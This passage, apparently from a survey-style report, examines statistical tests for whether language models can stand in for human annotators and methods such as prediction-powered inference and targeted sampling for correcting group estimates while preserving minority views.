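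$$\text{mixed agreement} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{human–human agreement}) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{human–model agreement})$$

For MultiPref, a mixed agreement of 0.208 means that the model agrees with people at only 0.17, compared with 0.28 between two people.

By the same formula, a pass is worthless when human agreement is too low. A model that answers at random has zero agreement with people, so it lowers the panel's agreement by two thirds. That loss is within the margin whenever human agreement is below 0.13. In simulations that also required the loss to be significantly smaller than the margin, a random model never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 62–92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

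The main simulations gave every item a correct label, so the test's decisions could be checked. With four possible labels and 200 items, models that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, while models that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. Reducing the number of items to 100 lowered the better models' pass rate to 88%. With two labels and 200 items, the better models passed 82% of the time, so a developer testing choices between A and B needs more items.

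### Results on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that made the model reason before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When they used the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, 95 passed, but trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

The table shows four of the text datasets, with results for 11 models that reasoned before answering.

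| Dataset | Human agreement | Permitted loss | Lowest permitted agreement | Mixed agreement, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 (safety of conversations) | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| MultiPref (preferences between responses) | 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.208 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| CEBaB (star ratings in restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.692 | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Loneliness (intensity of loneliness) | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 0.18 to 0.61 |

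Every model passed on CEBaB and none passed on Loneliness, so the task mattered more than the model. On MultiPref, seven of the 11 models kept average agreement above the limit of 0.208, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. But a model can average above the limit and still fail. On DICES-350, seven models averaged above the limit of 0.12, but even with their best prompts, only four passed: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 3 12B. Although Gemma is a small open model, it had the highest agreement on this dataset, while the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest.

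One of the image datasets, CIFAR-10H, comes with correct answers, so the test can be checked on real data. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, as in identifying objects in pictures. It is weaker evidence that the test works for tasks like judging safety, where people disagree for good reasons.

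The models in these experiments received the task and its guidelines but no persona, so a developer who wants to add simulated raters with personas, such as 60-year-old teachers, would have to test those separately.

### Larger and smaller groups of raters

Omar and colleagues also simulated ten raters divided into two groups, each with its own correct label for every item. The splits ranged from nine-to-one to five-to-five. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates. When the larger group dominated, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the people in that group.

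A simple case shows why. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another. Members of the same group always agree. The two groups use each label equally often, but their answers are unrelated. Two random raters belong to the same group 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so human agreement is 0.68. The permitted loss is 0.032, so mixed agreement must stay above 0.648. The formula for mixed panels gives these results for the four kinds of model in the simulation.

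| The model follows | Human–model agreement | Mixed agreement | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group | 0.80 | 0.76 | Yes |
| The smaller group | 0.20 | 0.36 | No |
| Either group, half the time each | 0.50 | 0.56 | No |
| Either group, in proportion to its size | 0.68 | 0.68 | Yes |

A developer trying to add the smaller group's missing views would want the model in the second row, but that model would fail the test. The model in the first row would pass easily, even though it leaves those views out entirely.

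It also raises agreement from 0.68 to 0.76. In the real experiments, 49 of the 71 passing combinations also raised agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be a better choice than another person from the same pool. That is reasonable if the developer wants one answer per item, since a model may make fewer careless mistakes than a tired rater. But a model that always gives the most common answer would also raise agreement. If the spread of opinion matters, a rise in agreement is a warning sign. The standard test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

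### Testing within each group

Omar and colleagues propose two variants for developers who want to preserve different views. One runs the test separately on each group's judgments. It requires a group label for every judgment, at least three judgments per item from each group, and about 100 such items.

Few datasets have this much data on small groups. MultiPref has four raters per pair, so no pair can have three raters from each of two groups. POPQUORN has about nine raters per comment on its offensiveness task. If 12% of raters belong to a group and raters see comments at random, only about 8% of the 1,500 comments, or a little over 100, will have at least three raters from that group.

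The team divided the 123 raters in DICES-350 into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, with between 7 and 75 raters in each. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group exposed a mismatch with one group that pooling had averaged out. The evidence for this is fairly weak. All the failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, some could occur by chance. Three models failing in the same group looks less like chance, but all three were tested against the same 22 people, so their failures are not independent.

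The threshold for passing also differed between groups. Latinx raters had the highest agreement, 0.25, so a model had to keep mixed agreement above 0.175. White raters had the lowest, 0.14, so a model only had to keep it above 0.054. A random model would have lowered agreement among White raters to about 0.05 and almost passed. Human agreement was below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, so passing in those groups is weak evidence that a model represents them.

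A simulated rater could pass convincingly in every group and still misrepresent people who disagree with their own group, because the test favors the most common view within each group. A developer could instead group raters by how they judged one set of items and run the test on another set, which would come closer to testing whether the simulation works for raters with minority views. Choosing panels whose members disagree doesn't work, because careless raters disagree too.

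### Testing in both directions

The other variant needs no group labels. A model passes only if it neither lowers nor raises agreement by more than the margin. In the example with two groups, the model that follows the larger group would fail because it raises agreement from 0.68 to 0.76, which is more than the margin of 0.032.

This equivalence test needs far more data. Omar and colleagues had to raise c from 0.1 to 0.125 to make it usable. Even then, simulated models that were exactly as error-prone as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure may therefore mean that the model differs from people, possibly because it makes fewer mistakes, or that there are too few items to tell.

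*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier equivalence test, called a statistical Turing test. It replaces each rater in turn with the model and checks whether agreement stays about the same. The test needs two separate groups of people who judged the same items. The paper's model passed on film ratings but not on judgments of whether political statements were true.

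Of the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, only DICES-350 met the requirements of all three tests. With each model's best prompt, nine of the 11 models passed the alternative annotator test, four passed AltRA-Test, and two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, passed the statistical Turing test. Both of these had failed among Latinx raters. Gemma, the only model to pass in every group, failed the Turing test because it raised agreement too much. So no model both passed in every group and passed the Turing test, although the Turing test's result depends on a margin for which its creators recommend no particular value.

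A model can also pass an equivalence test without reproducing any minority views. If the model that follows the larger group answers at random 15% of the time, its agreement with people falls from 0.80 to 0.68 (0.85 × 0.8), the same as agreement between two people. The panel then has the right amount of disagreement, but the model's share of it is random and doesn't reflect the smaller group's views.

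### A checklist for a filled or extended table

None of these tests shows directly whether a table has kept minority views, because they measure how much raters agree and not who holds which view. A developer can check each of the three standards on real judgments hidden from the model:

1. **Shares:** Choose items with many real judgments, hide half of them and fill the table using the rest. For each item, compare the share of each answer among the added judgments with its share among the hidden ones. Then average the differences over many items, because with 20 hidden judgments, the share of a view held by 20% of people varies by about nine points through chance alone. If the less common answers are consistently too rare, the method is removing dissent.
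2. **Person:** Hide some of each rater's judgments and predict them. Report accuracy separately for judgments that went against the majority of the other raters. Compare the result with predictions from the population term and from another rater's term. This check is impossible for a simulated rater who stands for no real person.
3. **Group:** Compare each group's average among the added judgments with its average among the hidden ones, and check that the gaps between groups are the right size. Where a group has at least three judgments per item and agreement of at least 0.2, run AltRA-Test within it as well. A sample of human judgments can correct a wrong average, but this doesn't correct the individual cells.

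DICES-350 has enough data for all three checks. MultiPref has four judgments per pair, which is enough for the person check and a rough version of the shares check. PRISM has one judgment per response, so it can be used to check only each person's overall accuracy and group averages across many responses.

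## Correcting group estimates with human judgments

Simulated judgments that are wrong on average can still be useful if the developer measures their average error. To do this, the developer collects a small random sample of real judgments, compares them with the model's answers in the same cells, and adjusts the model's overall average by the average difference.

### The average prediction plus the average error

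Suppose a model has filled 10,000 empty cells and labeled the comment offensive in 40% of them. The developer picks 200 of these cells at random and asks the raters themselves to judge the comments. The raters judge the comment offensive in 31% of the 200 cells, while the model predicted 39%. The model was 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 cells is 40 − 8 = 32%.

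This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write for an average as:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all cells}} f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sampled cells}} (y - f)$$

Here f is the model's prediction, y is the real judgment, N is the number of filled cells and n is the number of sampled ones. The first term is the average prediction and the second is the average error. The formula works whether the model is good or bad, because a random sample measures the average error whatever its cause. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator".

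The developer could also ignore the model and report the raters' own 31%. But the model gave the sampled cells 39% and all the cells 40%, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly milder comments. The formula adds a point to allow for this. How much it helps depends on how closely the predictions track real judgments. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give an approximation for well-scaled predictions:

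$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{n}{1 - R^2}$$

R² is the share of the variation in judgments that the predictions explain. Llama's persona-prompted ratings of offensiveness had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, which makes R² about 0.22. Combining such predictions with 100 human judgments would therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 128 human judgments alone. Wei and Zhu found smaller gains on two large US surveys, where models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by 7–12% on average and language models increased it by less than 3%.

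Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than the human judgments alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) therefore gives the predictions an adjustable weight. With a weight of 0.5, the predictions in the example above would add half a point to the raters' 31% instead of a full point. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions on three survey questions with 100 human answers each. Giving the predictions full weight was, on average, equivalent to losing 32–43 of the 100 answers. Using adjusted weights, which averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, was equivalent to gaining 1–7 answers.

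Choosing the weight also takes data. For judgments that follow a bell curve, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the adjusted estimate improves on human data alone only if the correlation between predictions and judgments is above 1/√(n−2), where n is the number of human judgments. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 judgments but 0.32 with 12, about as many as a small group might get.

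### One correction for two groups

Now suppose 90% of the 10,000 cells belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority group. The model predicts that each group will find 40% of the comments offensive, but the majority finds 30% offensive and the minority 50%. The table leaves out sampling error.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| True share | 30% | 50% | 32% |
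| After one pooled correction | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| After a separate correction for each group | 30% | 50% | 32% |

The average error in the pooled sample is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = −8 points. Subtracting 8 points makes the estimate exactly right for the whole sample and nearly right for the majority, but it moves the minority's estimate from 10 points too low to 18 points too low.

Mozer derives the general rule that a pooled correction leaves each group's estimate off by the difference between that group's average error and the pooled average error. Collecting more judgments doesn't remove this difference; it only measures the −8 more exactly. The correction also shifts both groups' estimates equally, so the estimated gap between them stays at the model's value of zero instead of the true 20 points. This table would meet the shares standard for the whole population but fail the group standard.

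Krsteski and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data on Americans' daily calorie intake. They corrected a trained model's estimates with one pooled sample of 100 people. The error fell for six of the seven groups they report, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Women made up half the data, so a pooled correction can hurt even a large group. Small groups are at greater risk because they have less influence on the average.

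If the model makes much the same mistake for everyone, though, a pooled correction helps a great deal. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, had language models estimate how 20 demographic and political groups answered 246 recent US poll questions. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was on average as accurate as a poll of 27 people from the group. They then added the model's predicted gap between the group and the whole population to the population's real result, which amounts to a pooled correction. This made the estimates as accurate as a poll of 116 people, and putting the real overall result in the prompt raised that number to 163.

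So pooled corrections were useful for these groups, whose errors were strongly correlated with those for the population. But these figures are averages over many questions and groups, and a developer can't tell whether a particular group is an exception without asking some of its members.

Correcting each group separately requires enough judgments from each one. About 20 of the 200 random cells in the example would belong to the minority. Without help from the predictions, a share estimated from 20 judgments has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 3 for the majority's 180. The minority's standard error would be slightly larger than the 10-point error the developer is trying to remove.

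### Sending more judgments where the model errs

One response is to collect more judgments from the groups that the model gets most wrong. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, call their version of this Perspective-Driven Inference. They tested it on 1,000 judgments from each of POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness tasks. All the real judgments already existed, but the method could look at only 200 of them:

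1. A language model rates the text in all 1,000 cells.
2. The method reveals 100 real judgments chosen at random.
3. A second model, built from decision trees, learns to predict the language model's squared error from the rater's demographic traits.
4. The method reveals the other 100 judgments in three batches. The chance of choosing a cell is proportional to its predicted error, with some uniform sampling mixed in so that no cell is ruled out. The error predictor retrains after each batch.
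5. Each revealed judgment gets a weight of one over its chance of selection, so a judgment with a 10% chance counts as ten and one with a 40% chance counts as 2.5.
6. Each group gets its own correction, using these weights and the adjustable weight on predictions.

The reweighting in step 5 matters because the sampling can favor some members of a group over others. If the error predictor causes extra judgments to be collected from men over 50, the unweighted sample would overstate men's share of the over-50s.

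The main experiment used GPT-5.2 as the language model, and it predicted raters aged 50 and over less well than any other age group. The next table shows the results for this group over 20 repetitions. Coverage is how often the 95% confidence interval contained the group's average in the full 1,000 judgments, and error is the estimate's average distance from that group average, in percentage points.

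| Method | Politeness: coverage | Politeness: error | Offensiveness: coverage | Offensiveness: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 90% | 11.46 | 15% | 27.90 |
| GPT-5.2 with examples | 75% | 16.31 | 35% | 24.54 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona prompt | 85% | 12.87 | 15% | 28.40 |
| Corrected, uniform sampling | 85% | 13.63 | 90% | 5.64 |
| Corrected, targeted sampling | 95% | 11.23 | 95% | 5.24 |

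On offensiveness, correcting the model with a uniform sample of human judgments cut the error from at least 24 points to 5.64, and targeting the sample removed only another 0.4. Coverage under the two sampling methods, 90% and 95%, differed by one repetition out of 20. Targeting helped more on politeness, where it lowered the error by 2.4 points compared with uniform sampling, but the result was hardly better than GPT-5.2's uncorrected estimate.

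### What targeting costs

With targeting, the average error over all age groups rose from 6.35 to 7.10 points on politeness and from 3.86 to 6.04 on offensiveness.

| Age | Judgments, uniform | Judgments, targeted | Error, uniform | Error, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 2.38 | 7.31 |
| 35–49 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 3.57 | 5.57 |
| 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.64 | 5.24 |

The error for the youngest group tripled, but the group lost only two of its 87 judgments, too few to explain the change. The more likely cause is the reweighting, which adds variance by letting a few heavily weighted judgments dominate a group's estimate. Mehrotra and colleagues mention this effect when they discuss other datasets. They present the method as a way to help the worst-served group, not as a general improvement on uniform sampling.

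Targeting also changed the sample little. On politeness, it raised the number of judgments from people over 50 from 9.2 to 12.2 out of 200. Each cell's chance of selection depends on its predicted error, so a small group still gets few judgments unless its error is many times larger than everyone else's. A fixed quota would be simpler. The 1,000 politeness judgments included roughly 46 from people over 50, and a developer who knew in advance that this group mattered could have collected 30 of them. Random sampling within each group would also make the weights within that group equal. Mehrotra and colleagues did not compare their method with quotas.

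The team looked for the same pattern in three more datasets with a different language model. On ratings of sarcasm, the model erred most often for Black raters. Targeting gave them 31.7 judgments instead of 22.9 and lowered their error from 8.67 to 8.21 points, but the average error across ethnic groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51. The other two datasets, on irony and hate speech, showed no clear difference in error rates between groups, so the team did not run the method on them.

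The hate speech data, which consist of tweets about Brexit, show that two groups can need separate corrections even when the model's error rates for them are similar. One group of raters called 21% of the tweets hateful and the other 5%. The model's error rates for the two groups were 17% and 21%, a difference that could be chance, so there is little reason to target either group. But without a persona prompt, the model gives a tweet the same label whoever the rater is, so it would miss nearly all of the 16-point gap between the groups, and a pooled correction would not restore it.

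### Simulations with a 10% minority

Mehrotra and colleagues also simulated 10,000 yes-or-no judgments, 9,000 belonging to one group and 1,000 to another. The simulated language model flipped the true answer at a rate that depended on the group. Targeted sampling gave better estimates for the smaller group, while uniform sampling was slightly better for the larger one. Targeting had the clearest advantage when the minority made up less than 10% of the data or the model's error rate was more than 20 points higher for the minority. The size of the initial random sample mattered little as long as it used less than half the budget.

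The paper gives conflicting accounts of how large the budget should be. The main text says that targeting is worthwhile only when people judge at least 20% of the items, but the appendix says that its advantage is greatest when the budget is small. If the main text is right, the method is less useful than it seems, because 20% of this dataset is 2,000 judgments, and a uniform sample of that size would already include about 200 from the minority.

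### Recovering a group's view of each item

All these estimates are averages over many items, so they can combine a group's judgments of different comments. Estimating a small group's view of each comment takes many more judgments. *NUTMEG* addresses this problem using only real judgments. It assumes that each group has one true answer to every item, and that each rater gives that answer except when answering carelessly, which happens at a different rate for each rater. The model estimates the answers and the rates together.

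In the simulations, 150 raters judged 500 items with two possible labels. One test set the carelessness rate at 10% and varied the size of the minority and the number of judgments per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five judgments per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy required more than 15 judgments per item.

The number of minority judgments explains most of this. Five random raters from the first population include 1.5 minority raters on average, and so do 15 from the second. But 17% of items have no minority rater with five raters from the first population (0.7⁵), compared with 21% with 15 from the second (0.9¹⁵), so even 15 raters from the second do not quite match five from the first. Assigning two minority raters to every item would provide more minority judgments than 15 random raters do and would cost much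 less.

The 92% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. The groups disagreed on only 20% of the items, so copying the majority's true answers would have been 80% accurate for the minority. If all the errors were on the disputed items, the model got 40% of those wrong.

Careless answers make the problem worse because they look like dissent. In another test, a fifth of the raters belonged to the minority and each item had five judgments. Raising the carelessness rate from zero to 25% lowered accuracy for the minority by 4.22% on average.

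On POPQUORN's politeness ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to each group's real spread of answers than models trained on majority votes or on every individual judgment. The models did not differ significantly on offensiveness.

### Dividing the budget between questions

Some questions need human judgments more than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget when every question matters equally and every answer costs the same:

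$$n_q \propto \sqrt{A_q}$$

A is the variance in people's answers to question q that the predictions don't explain. A question whose A is four times as large as another's should get twice as many human answers. Nobody knows A before the survey, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict it from the wording of the question, using earlier surveys that both people and a language model answered.

On two surveys, this lowered the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with dividing the human answers evenly among the questions and ignoring the model. The correction alone, with an even division, lowered it by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing how to divide the human answers among the questions. For 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in the other, the best weight on the language model's predictions was zero.

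The same reasoning suggests that Perspective-Driven Inference, which targets cells with a large squared error, should instead send extra judgments to groups with a lot of scatter. Squared error combines a consistent mistake with unpredictable scatter. If the model rates every comment exactly one point too low for older raters, a single judgment is enough to reveal the mistake, but if it is one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half, the average takes many judgments to estimate. Mehrotra and colleagues worry that their method oversamples groups whose members disagree among themselves, but those are the groups whose averages take the most judgments to estimate.

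A developer may also want to train the language model on some of the human judgments. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between training and correction, and found the lowest bias with 20% for training and 80% for correction. The two sets must be separate, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small.

### What a corrected average leaves out

None of these corrections shows what Elif would choose. In the invented example, the developer learns that the minority finds 50% of comments offensive, not 40%. To make the table match, the developer would have to change a tenth of the minority's cells from "fine" to "offensive", but the correction doesn't show which ones. Krsteski and colleagues stress that the simulated answers remain biased after the estimate is corrected. A reward model trained on those answers would learn from the uncorrected judgments.

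The developer also has to specify the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. Mehrotra and colleagues treated gender, age and education separately, so they have estimates for women and for people over 50, but not for women over 50 specifically. Each added trait leaves fewer human judgments per group, and Wei and Zhu warn that corrections for very small groups can be unstable.

Minorities of opinion that cut across demographic groups are even harder to identify. As the example of Dana and Elif showed, a group's average can be exactly right without showing who dissents. NUTMEG could in principle group people by how they judged earlier items, though its experiments used only known groups. Grouping people this way would require enough real judgments from each person to tell a consistent dissenter from a careless rater.

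The correction also can't make up for judgments that are missing not at random. If the people most offended by a comment keep refusing to judge it, sending more requests to their group won't supply their missing judgments.
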